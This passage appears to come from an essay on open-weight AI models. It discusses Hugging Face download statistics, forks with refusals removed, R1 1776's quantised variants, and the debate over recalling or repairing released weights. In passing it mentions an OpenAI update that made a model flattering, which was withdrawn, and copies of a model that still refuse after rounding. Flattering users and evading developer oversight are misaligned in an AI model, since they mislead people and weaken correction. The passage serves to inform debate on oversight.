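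About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular, 0.01% of all models, account for 49.6% of downloads. The 6,000 models that no longer refuse make up about 0.3% of the site's models, but that share is a poor measure of how much people use them. Downloads within this group are also concentrated. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of modified open models, found that the top 5% of providers had over 60% of the downloads.

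Forks can still become popular. Perplexity's model card lists 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month, and 11 fine-tuned and 12 quantised versions. Hugging Face reports that unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them adapt other people's models or shrink them to run on ordinary computers. Most of these copies aren't meant to behave differently from the original, but shrinking a model can change its behaviour anyway, as happened with R1 1776.

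Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, which inflates the counts for small models in particular, while a company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. As the radio station WYSU (2026) explains, people can run open models offline on their own computers, so the developers can't monitor what happens. The developer of an open model can't count how many people use it each day and then reduce that number to zero, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o.

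### Recall and repair

Critics of open release emphasise that published weights can't be recalled, so any mistake in them is permanent. With a closed model, a developer who discovers a dangerous behaviour can withdraw that version within a day, as OpenAI did with the flattering update.

Defenders of open models reply that outsiders can study and repair them without waiting for the developer. Hugging Face argues that openness helps regulators examine how a model works and lets public institutions adapt it to local data and law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. Much of the evidence on whether suppression lasts comes from open models, because the researchers had to retrain them repeatedly. Rager and colleagues discovered the effect of rounding only because they could run both versions of R1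 1776 themselves.

Outsiders can repair a model, but their fix, like one from the original developer, helps only those who install it. China Media Project points out that retraining is expensive and that no rule requires companies to do it. Nvidia, for example, began offering DeepSeek's R1 to its business customers in January 2025. China Media Project tested a trial version and found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the model. Nvidia's policy left such adaptation to the customers.

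The critics have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether a behaviour can go extinct. A repaired fork adds a better variant to the population without deleting the worse one. When Perplexity corrected its own service in April 2025, all its users got the unrounded model, but anyone who had already made a rounded copy still had a model that refused.
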